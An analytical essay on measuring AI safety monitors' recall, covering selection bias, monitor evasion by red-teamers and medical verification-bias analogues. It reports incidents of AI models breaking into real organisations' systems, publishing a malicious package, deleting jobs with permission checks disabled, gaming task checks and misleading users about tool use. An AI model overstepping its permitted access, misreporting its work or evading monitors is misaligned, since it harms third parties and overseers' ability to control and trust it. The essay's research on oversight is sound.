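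In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested whether monitors that read a model's internal activity can detect harm that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. They tested 38 such monitors on 15 models, using reworded requests, and let each monitor flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model itself refused. Monitors that read the activity just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. But this gain followed each model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the researchers' word search had counted as answers. Monitors that read the activity at the end of the request depended much less on that decision, but they caught fewer harmful requests than the models refused.

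### Training on known misbehaviour

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a monitor on misbehaviour that is easy to collect helps it catch kinds that are harder to collect. They assembled 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless responses to the same tasks. They tested 22 language models as monitors, then trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on up to 153,581 further samples. The training data covered safety violations, such as insecure code, and sycophancy and bias, where a misleading hint sways the model's answer. It contained no specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is checked, such as inventing academic references after learning that nobody will verify them.

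Each cell below gives recall, then the false positive rate. Yang and colleagues did not hold the false positive rate fixed, so the two numbers have to be read together.

| Training data | Insecure code | Gaming in coding tasks | Gaming in written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41%, 29% | 51%, 35% | 67%, 11% |
| Safety violations in code | 100%, 3% | 14%, 6% | 53%, 0% |
| Sycophancy in written answers | 79%, 67% | 93%, 89% | 99%, 64% |
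| Everything | 100%, 2% | 30%, 7% | 65%, 2% |

The monitor trained on safety violations in code caught every case of insecure code in the test, but only 14% of the gaming in coding tasks, a failure it hadn't seen in training. Its false alarm rate was twice as high on the gaming test, so a stricter threshold can't explain the drop. This is strong evidence that recall on unfamiliar failures (b) can be far below recall on familiar ones (a). The monitor trained on sycophancy caught 93% of the gaming, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless coding responses, so it barely distinguished the two.

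Yang and colleagues conclude that training on everything failed to generalise to gaming, because recall in coding tasks fell from 51% to 30%. But the false positive rate also fell, from 35% to 7%. The monitor flagged about 1.5 gaming responses for every harmless one before training, and more than four afterwards. For written answers, recall barely changed while the false positive rate dropped from 11% to 2%, a clear improvement on a kind of misbehaviour that the training data didn't contain. Training seems to have made the monitor's flags on new kinds of misbehaviour more reliable but, in coding tasks, also much rarer. To find out whether the trained monitor would catch more gaming at the same false positive rate, someone would have to adjust the thresholds and rerun the test.

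The gap could also arise because unfamiliar failures are harder to detect than familiar ones. The results on insecure code suggest this is not the full explanation. Yang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues took their insecure code from the same published collection. Feng and colleagues' guard had no such examples in training and caught none, while Yang and colleagues' trained monitor caught them all. The monitors and thresholds differ, but the code can't be intrinsically hard to recognise if a small model learned to recognise all of it.

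### Monitors that adapt during use

If a fixed monitor misses new kinds of failure, a team could keep updating it as failures appear. Whether this works depends on how the team learns about the failures and how it uses what it learns.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) added small classifiers, called probes, to existing safety classifiers. The probes use a safety classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to be wrong, and they reverse the ones that probably are. These estimates require no labels, so they can also serve as an alarm. If the share of doubtful verdicts stays above normal, people label a sample of recent traffic and refit the probes.

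Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten families of harm left out of the probes' training. In each run, the share of traffic from one new family rose steadily from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new family had reached 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 420 items from it would have arrived. On traffic with no new family, 14 of 90 runs produced a false alarm.

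In a separate set of 100 runs, refitting the probes with at most 1,200 new labels repaired 79. A run counted as repaired if recall was no more than five points below its level before the change and the false positive rate was no more than five points above. In one run with reported starting levels, recall was 81% and the false positive rate was 1.9% before the change. Refitting often changed little, since recall rose in only 44 of the 79 repaired runs and the median change was 1.4 points.

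Problems arose when new families arrived one after another. After each repair, the system counted the latest family as normal traffic and reset its alarm accordingly. In the longest of five such sequences, harmful campaigns eventually made up more than half of this "normal" traffic. Two of the sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm, one involving fraud and the other material harm. Campaigns that raised no alarm were not labelled, so Sandoval and Topcu note that nobody could confirm whether these two were harmless. A test suite built from past incidents would also gain no cases from them.

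Robots offer an easier setting, because someone can usually see whether a robot completed its task even when the monitor raised no alarm. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) used these outcomes to update a failure monitor after every attempt. In simulation, they changed the lighting, the objects, the camera position and the wear on the robot. On a test of ten long tasks, the updated monitor flagged 80% of failing attempts after a change, compared with 58% for a fixed version, both at a false positive rate of about 10%.

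The monitor gives each attempt a risk score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Jadhav and colleagues adjusted that threshold with a simple rule:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (A − 0.1)

Here A is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. An alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and an attempt without one lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold settles where one attempt in ten triggers an alarm. Jadhav and colleagues applied the rule only after successful attempts, where every alarm is false, and this holds the false positive rate near 10%. Applying it after every attempt gave very different results on the tasks they had used to design the monitor.

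| Attempts that move the threshold | Failing attempts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful ones only | 94.1% | 8.2% |
| All | 29.4% | 0.5% |

When every attempt counts, the rule holds alarms near 10% of attempts, however many fail. If a third of attempts fail, even a perfect monitor would have to miss most of the failures. The reported figures fit this explanation, since alarms on 29.4% of the failed third and 0.5% of the successful two thirds add up to about 10% of all attempts. Each failure the monitor catches raises the threshold and makes the next one harder to catch, so recall falls as failures become more common.

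A team that adjusts its monitor to keep the review queue at a fixed length creates the same feedback. With a third of attempts failing, the rule that counts every attempt would produce a precision of about 97%, compared with 85% for the better rule. Reviewers would see no sign of trouble in the queue, because it would contain almost no false alarms even though the monitor missed seven failures in ten. The failures it still caught would have the highest risk scores, so a suite built from them would be especially easy.

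The 94% figure overstates how useful the better rule is, because it includes alarms raised late in an attempt. Failing attempts in the simulation ran until the time limit, so a monitor that used only elapsed time would have flagged them all, with a false positive rate of 10.1%. On the ten long tasks, the updated monitor flagged 48% of failures within the time the fastest successful attempt took, compared with 39% for the fixed monitor. On recordings of real robots, the updated monitor ranked failures less accurately than the fixed one before the task changed and more accurately afterwards.

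When a monitor stops the robot, no one can see whether the attempt would have failed, which is the selective labels problem again. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this by stopping a random half of the attempts that raised an alarm and letting the rest finish. The monitor learned almost as well as before. The study did not test stopping every flagged attempt, which would leave the monitor no outcomes from those attempts to learn from.

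### Invented failures and natural ones

Researchers chose or wrote the new failures in these experiments, so the results can't show how far b falls below a for any monitor in use. Average recall depends on which failures a benchmark includes. Without the two kinds of tool deception and the insecure code, Feng and colleagues' guard would average 54% on new kinds instead of 31%. Jadhav and colleagues chose the strength of each simulated change to get a failure rate of about 40%. Sandoval and Topcu's new families are categories from an existing dataset, which Llama Guard 3 may have been trained on in some form.

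Familiarity with a monitor may lead people to invent failures that it can already detect. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the agents wrote checks into their Seaquest programs to detect when something had gone wrong. These checks missed 39% of the failures caused by changes that the researchers wrote themselves, and 59% of those caused by changes written without any view of the programs or their results. The second figure has a wide 95% interval, from 35% to 80%, because a few changes caused most of the failures.

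A test can use natural failures instead of planted ones, though they are difficult to label. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to hard physics questions. Eight monitors looked for mistakes in the reasoning. Their balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the share of sound solutions left unflagged) averaged 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. It rose to 80% when the monitors also received the correct final answer.

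Nearly all of the gain in recall came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where recall rose by 30 points. Recall did not improve on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The monitors had become better at comparing answers, which doesn't help when a failure produces a result that looks right. Establishing the correct labels required physicists, a debate between AI models and a final judge. The physicists and the AI models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time.

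### An experiment to measure the error directly

No published study appears to have built a test suite from a monitor's own catches and measured how far a later version's score on it differs from that version's recall. That difference can be calculated from the counts in Karne's study and in Yang's study of gates for agent actions, but those studies compared separately built monitors, none of which was developed using another's catches.

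A direct experiment needs failures identified without relying on any monitor. Researchers could collect these from tasks whose outcomes a program can check, as Cao and colleagues did. They would divide the failures into an earlier and a later period, then randomly split the earlier ones into a development half and a held-out half. They would run version 1 of the monitor on all the failures, and the ones it caught in the development half would become the test suite. A team or an AI agent would then build version 2 with access to that suite, but not to the failures version 1 missed or to the held-out half.

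The researchers would then set version 2 to a fixed false positive rate and measure four numbers:

- S, its score on the suite
- H, its recall on version 1's catches in the held-out half
- E, its recall on all failures in the held-out half
- L, its recall on all failures from the later period

The gap between the suite score and recall on later failures divides into three parts:

S − L = (S − H) + (H − E) + (E − L)

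The first part is adaptive overfitting, because S and H differ only in whether the team could tune version 2 on the cases. The second is selection bias, and the third is distribution shift. If the four recall figures were 95%, 90%, 65% and 55%, the suite would overstate recall on later failures by 40 percentage points. Overfitting would account for 5 of those points, selection bias for 25 and distribution shift for 10.

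The experiment would not have to be very large. With 400 failures in the earlier period and a version 1 that catches 60% of them, the suite would have about 120 cases. The margin of error would be about five percentage points for H and seven for E. Finding 400 natural failures would take the most work, since at one failure per thousand transcripts it would mean checking 400,000 transcripts. A trial using Feng and colleagues' benchmark, which already has more than 10,000 labelled failures, would take less work, but the cases are invented.

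Researchers could run the experiment twice, once with a version 2 that shares version 1's underlying model and once with a version 2 built on a different model. The selection error should be larger when the two versions miss similar failures. Researchers could also add version 2's catches to the suite, build a version 3 and repeat the process for several rounds. Comparing S with E in each round would show whether the suite score keeps rising after recall stops improving.

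## The published record of monitors in use

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how well their monitors catch failures by their own AI agents. Most describe recall on failures that someone staged or had already noticed, so they don't show what share of all failures the monitors catch in use. Anthropic provided better evidence about what goes unnoticed when it searched its stored transcripts in the summer of 2026 and found serious failures that no one had detected.

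### Recall on staged failures

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic tested the offline monitor for its coding agents on four sets of constructed transcripts.

| Test set | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks with simulated tool results | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks from Apollo Research scholars | 46 | 98% |
| Real transcripts edited by hand to contain an attack | 5 | 5 of 5 |

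With 187 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 86% to 94%. With five cases, a perfect score is consistent with any recall above about 48%. These intervals account only for chance in which cases were drawn from the same source, not for the difference between attacks researchers thought of and failures agents actually commit.

The five edited transcripts come closest to real use. The editors started from real sessions that offered a good opportunity for a harmful action, and they did not revise their edits in response to a monitor's verdicts. Repeatedly revising an attack until a monitor misses or catches it tunes the test to that monitor.

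Anthropic tested only the first model in the pipeline, not the filter that discards common false alarms. It also reported that neither the monitor nor Anthropic's employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage the company worries about. How reassuring this is depends on what share of actions the monitor read. If it read only one in ten, the guaranteed minimum for most employees, and had a recall of 91%, it would flag a single act of sabotage about 9% of the time. With ten independent acts, the chance of at least one flag would be about 60%. The monitor read a larger share than that minimum, but the filter could still have discarded a flag.

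Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares two versions of a monitor that reads both an agent's input and its output. Only the later version writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table gives the share of cases each version flagged.

| Test set | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
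| Hidden side tasks (SHADE-Arena), agent without extended reasoning | 89% | 94% |
| Hidden side tasks (SHADE-Arena), agent with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Hidden side tasks that Mythos Preview completed (Minimal-LinuxBench) | 70% | 93% |
| A public test for monitors (MonitorBench Hard) | 90% | 87% |
| Transcripts staged by people in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
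| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version did better on most of the staged sets, but it also flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic. Some of its gain may therefore come from flagging more traffic of every kind.

A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, also spent three weeks devising attacks on the pipeline. When the results are counted by strategy rather than by transcript, the earlier version withstood five out of ten medium-effort strategies, and the later version withstood 7.5. This comparison puts the earlier version at a disadvantage, because the tester had worked mostly against it. Phang and colleagues found the same disadvantage in language models tested on questions that people had written to fool a similar model.

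Both versions caught about 0% of attacks that used the tester's best strategy. Recall on staged attacks can therefore be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on which attacks the evaluators include. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find and use the most effective strategies without being told about them. If that is right, the higher figures are more relevant to the current risk, but using them to estimate that risk requires a judgement about the model as well as a measurement of the monitor.

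The April update also includes a first test of the second-stage filter. GovAI had criticised the lack of such a test. Anthropic inserted the five transcripts from its internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter passed four of them on to researchers. With only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is 28% to over 99%. The filter discards 95% of what the first stage flags, and Anthropic said it regularly changes the filter's rules without measuring the effect on recall. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter for its other offline monitor, which reads only the agent's output.

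In two real incidents, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both, but the second stage did not bring either to a researcher's attention, probably because it concentrates on the most dangerous forms of misbehaviour. A test of the first stage alone would therefore count both as successes. Whether they count as misses for the whole pipeline depends on its purpose, but Anthropic considered them clear violations of what the user wanted and said the pipeline should have surfaced them.

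Anthropic's August 2026 risk report names eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely to succeed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi argues that this would be good evidence about unforeseen threats only if nobody had considered the eight while designing the safeguards, as with a held-out test set. The objection applies equally to a monitor's recall on staged attacks. If the same people choose the threats, write the monitor's instructions and stage the attacks, the monitor may do well on the tests and still miss a failure that none of those people imagined.

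### Failures that someone else noticed

In March 2026, OpenAI reported a perfect score on cases that employees had flagged themselves. This is a better test than replaying the monitor's own past detections, because employees could have reported a case that the monitor had missed. But GovAI raises the serious objection that employees may notice only blatant cases.

Suppose half of all failures are blatant and half are subtle. A monitor that catches every blatant failure and a fifth of the subtle ones has a recall of 60%. If employees report only blatant failures, the monitor will have flagged every failure they report, however many there are. With only 20 reports, a perfect result would be consistent with a recall of 83% even on the kinds of failure that employees notice.

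The seven real transcripts in Anthropic's April update provide a similar test. They involved the same sort of dangerous actions that Anthropic had described when it released Mythos Preview, and people or systems outside the offline pipeline had often flagged them first. The later version of the monitor caught five of the seven, a lower share than on any of the staged sets in the table. With only seven cases, the 95% interval runs from 29% to 96%, which is too wide to show that real failures are harder to catch. Seven cases are also too few to show that the later version was worse than the earlier one, which caught six.

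The test cases can also come from a second monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic uses to look for misuse by the public. After each reply, the Claude model receives a short added instruction to judge the safety of the conversation it has just had. With Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labelled high priority. The self-assessment's false positive rate was 1%.

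The 78% was measured on conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, so it doesn't count harmful conversations that both monitors missed. If the classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations and all its flags were right, self-assessment's recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The 94% has the same limit, and it also leaves out serious misuse that the classifier gave a low priority.

Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and that it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Because the other methods had all missed this misuse, a test suite built from their past detections could not have revealed the gap.

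### Anthropic's search for unauthorised access

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

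Anthropic began its search on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In all six, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

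In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic learned of these failures only because another company had disclosed a problem of its own, not through any of the usual detection channels. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to the test that had produced the package.

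The search also missed some transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the large volume of material quickly, and that this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the set, which included the fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

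The first search found three of the four known incidents, or 75%. Those three were the only known incidents in the 141,006 transcripts it covered. The fourth was in a January transcript outside that set, so a better detector running on the same transcripts would still have missed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and logs from subordinate agents. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were similar or worse.

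Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, because missing one would have shown Anthropic that something was wrong with the search. But a search that finds only 60% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time, even if the four were a random sample. They were not a random sample, because all four came from tests by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them before it designed the search. Finding them is therefore weak evidence of how well the search would detect an incident that looked different. Statisticians can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases both missed, but only if the searches are sufficiently independent.

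The failure to find a fifth incident is more informative because the search covered much more material. Suppose the search detects 60% of incidents of this kind. It would miss a single remaining incident 40% of the time, but if five remained, it would miss all of them only about 1% of the time, assuming its misses were independent. Finding no fifth incident is therefore good evidence against many more similar break-ins but much weaker evidence against one or two. It provides no evidence about failures that leave no sign of internet access, because the first pass did not look for them.

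thezvi cites the July incidents against the idea that Anthropic would notice if its models behaved badly, since it had not noticed these until it went looking. The criticism is fair as a judgement of the whole system, but it doesn't reveal the recall of any monitor. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, so a monitor may never have read the runs in question.

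METR is now investigating all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Some earlier outside reviewers had much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR based only on the company's internal version of that report. Without transcripts, a reviewer can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its recall figures but can't measure recall independently.

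### Replaying the incidents

The models in these tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later tested whether several of its monitors would have caught the incidents.

| Monitor | Result | Existed before the search? |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors that block an action before it runs | Caught the behaviour "reliably" | No |
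| Cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents | Yes |
| Auto mode classifiers for coding agents | Would have blocked two of the three | Yes |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others | No |

These incidents make a better test set than a collection of past catches, because none of the monitors had to detect them for them to enter the set. The replay also tests different types of monitor on the same cases. But there are very few cases. Catching two out of three is consistent with a recall from 9% to 99%, and catching all three is consistent with any recall above 29%.

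The live blocking monitors had another advantage because Anthropic built them in response to the incidents. Their success shows that the company fixed the problem it had found, but it is weaker evidence about how they would handle an unfamiliar failure. The results for the Fable 5 and auto mode classifiers are more informative about unfamiliar failures, provided that Anthropic had not adjusted those classifiers after learning of the incidents.

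The miss is the most instructive result, because the monitor was also new and Anthropic had designed it to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The offline monitor, which had access to that reasoning, treated the claim as true and judged that the actions were causing no real harm. Anthropic is now trying to make its offline monitors rely less on a model's own account of its situation.

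People at Anthropic initially made a similar mistake. In the July report, they attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test environments and said the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise. After weeks of further work, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model usually continued to attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

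This matters for incident-built suites because human reviewers supply the correct verdicts. If a reviewer and a monitor accept the same misleading explanation, the reviewer may label the case harmless, and the suite will count the monitor's miss as a correct answer. The error would remain until someone investigated the case more thoroughly, as Anthropic did here.

Anthropic has since added model tests based on the incidents. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave differently when the danger is real.

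The company writes that its pre-release testing now covers these specific incidents but "did not anticipate them". It had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. It expects that other gaps remain. The April update reported a similar experience with Mythos Preview, whose most worrying early behaviour appeared while employees were using it for complex work rather than in the company's tests.

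### Failures in traffic that no monitor read

Anthropic had disclosed in April that its offline monitoring did not cover most tests or reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A separate system monitored that training. The company stored most of its test transcripts, which made the searches in July and August possible.

The April update also argued that incomplete coverage of internal use was probably similar to a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall, because Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the gaps deliberately. This holds if failures are about as common in the traffic the monitor reads as in the traffic it doesn't. Suppose a monitor reads 80% of traffic and catches 90% of the failures there. If failures are spread evenly, its overall recall is 72%. If half of them occur in the unread 20%, which can happen without any model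 trying to avoid detection, its overall recall is 45%.

Such a concentration is likely in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, notes that these tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. It acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Since then, Anthropic has introduced a live classifier for high-risk tests and extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

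Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August covers events up to mid-July and describes the monitoring before those changes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of it, the sampling rates were the same as in April. The monitor that reads both input and output covered 25% of the consequential actions from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. Since April, the company had replaced this monitor's model with the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

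Sampling at these rates affects which failures enter a suite. If the system samples each call to the model independently at a rate of 0.2%, it will read at least one call from about 2% of ten-call sessions and 86% of 1,000-call sessions. Failures in long sessions would therefore be heavily overrepresented among the incidents, even if the monitor recognised failures in short sessions equally well. A team that knows its sampling rates can correct for this by giving more weight to cases from short sessions, provided the suite contains some.

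*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes a failure that left no transcript. An employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

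The two mass deletions in the April update at least left transcripts that Anthropic could use as test cases. Without a transcript, a team can't replay the failure through a new monitor, however serious the damage. It can stage a similar failure, but it has to guess what the agent read and wrote.

Detection can also stop for a whole group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags. This traffic therefore could not have added any cases to a suite built from those flags, and an empty log would have looked the same as a log from harmless users.

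Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts, excluding authorised attempts to test the safeguards, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. This result is reassuring to the extent that the second classifier has high recall, because reading the 62 transcripts can establish only that those flags were false alarms.

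### True alarms that reviewers dismissed

A monitor's correct detection can also be missing from the record of incidents. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its reinforcement learning environments, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. People then decide whether each flag is right. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

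The reviewers were under pressure because, by the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than people could fix or remove them. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. During that time, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings, and reinstated them only after repairs. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

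These monitors check training tasks rather than an agent's actions, but the same error can occur in any pipeline where a person confirms the flags. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss eight of the 80 correct flags in the invented week, which also had 999 false alarms. Only 72 failures then enter the suite as incidents, and the recorded precision falls from 7.4% to 6.7%, a change small enough to go unnoticed.

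The eight dismissed failures may do more harm if the team stores them with the false alarms. The suite will then label eight real failures "harmless", and a new version of the monitor will score higher if it ignores them. If reviewers tend to dismiss the same kind of failure, repeated tuning will gradually make the monitor miss that kind too. A second review of a random sample of dismissed flags would reveal the problem and take far less reading than a search of unflagged traffic.

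### Searching without a fixed list of failures

OpenAI has tried looking for failures without relying on a list drawn up in advance. In its work on production evaluations, researchers take conversations from real use, remove identifying details, and have a newer model write fresh replies. They then search the replies broadly for misbehaviour. In one such search, they found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched the web. They had not foreseen this behaviour, but once they had described it, they could use a targeted monitor to count how often it occurred.

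The broad search reveals that a kind of failure exists, and the targeted monitor estimates how common it is. A team that skipped the broad search would count zero cases of this behaviour because it would have no monitor for it. The estimate also depends on the targeted monitor's recall and precision, which researchers can check by reading a sample of replies, including some that the monitor did not flag.

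Using real conversations also makes the test cases more typical of what the model will encounter, but the test set is still incomplete. Replies written to past conversations can't reveal failures that arise only when people start using a new model for new kinds of work, and a search by an AI model can also miss some kinds of failure.

Anthropic has used human readers to look for what its automated systems miss. For the April update, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important settings, including the monitoring of reinforcement learning. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. Anthropic reports that they "did not observe many important false negatives". This is direct evidence about failures the automated systems missed, but readers cannot use it to estimate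 recall because Anthropic does not report how many transcripts the researchers drew at random or how many failures they found among them.

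## Other fields in which detection decides what is counted

Doctors, search engineers, antivirus researchers and banks also evaluate detectors on cases that some detector had to find first. Researchers in medicine and information retrieval have measured the resulting selection bias. Malware research is more useful for studying distribution shift, and payment fraud involves both problems.

### Patients who test negative

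Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. To measure it, researchers need to know which patients have the disease, and finding out often takes a biopsy or another invasive procedure. Doctors seldom order one after a negative test, so most of the cases the test missed stay undetected. This problem, called verification bias, complicates comparisons of screening tests.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of patients who tested positive and negative. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares with the disease among the patients in each group who had the definitive procedure. Then:

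corrected sensitivity = n₊p₊ / (n₊p₊ + n₋p₋)

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated cases among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so each missed case found by biopsy represents ten. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

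The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who had the procedure are typical of those who didn't. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers can't test this assumption with the same data. The formula can't be used for a suite made only of a monitor's own catches, because nobody has checked any unflagged cases, so p₋ is unknown.

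The error can be very large in heart disease, where the definitive test is angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries taken through a catheter. *Effects of adjustment for referral bias on the sensitivity and specificity* (2002) covers 14,273 patients who had a SPECT heart scan. Only 13% went on to angiography, and 95% of those had abnormal scans. *Referral Bias in the Diagnostic Performance of Exercise Testing with Imaging* pooled ten studies and found that doctors referred 30% of patients for angiography after an abnormal exercise test, compared with 2% after a normal one. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) works through a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain.

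| Heart test | Apparent sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| SPECT scan | 98% | 65% or 67%, depending on the formula |
| Exercise ultrasound | 85% | 33% |
| Exercise perfusion imaging | 87% | 36% |
| Stress ultrasound in emergency patients | 74% | 24% |

SPECT is itself a form of perfusion imaging, so the gap between 65% and 36% suggests that the corrected figures are uncertain too.

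The correction may have gone too far for the emergency patients. Of the 407 who tested negative, only 28 had angiography, and 15 of those had the disease. Applying the formula therefore means assuming that more than half of the other 379 also had it. Doctors may well have chosen the 28 because something else about them was worrying, in which case the corrected sensitivity of 24% is too low. Alonzo also describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that makes no assumption about unchecked patients and gives the full range of sensitivities the data allow, which for this study is 10% to 83%. A monitoring team would make the same mistake if it treated the unflagged transcripts that users complain about as typical of all unflagged transcripts.

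In prostate cancer screening, a correction can be checked against a more direct measurement. The usual test measures a blood protein called PSA. In 2003, Punglia and colleagues studied 6,691 men, of whom 705 had a biopsy because their PSA was above 2.6 nanograms per millilitre or a physical examination was suspicious. Karr (2003) explains in *Lowdown on PSA levels* that the test looked almost perfectly sensitive when judged on the biopsied men alone. Punglia's team used these men's results to model how the risk of cancer varied with PSA, age, race, family history and the examination, then applied the model to everyone else. After this correction, they estimated that the test detected only 18% of cancers in men under 60 and 35% in older men at the usual threshold of 4.1.

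*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (2005) reports on a trial that recommended a biopsy to every cancer-free man after seven years, whatever his PSA. About 65% of the 8,575 men in the analysis had at least one biopsy, and the threshold of 4.1 had a sensitivity of 20.5%. The trial excluded men whose initial PSA was above 3.0, which probably lowered the sensitivity, but the result still supports Punglia's main finding that the usual threshold missed most cancers.

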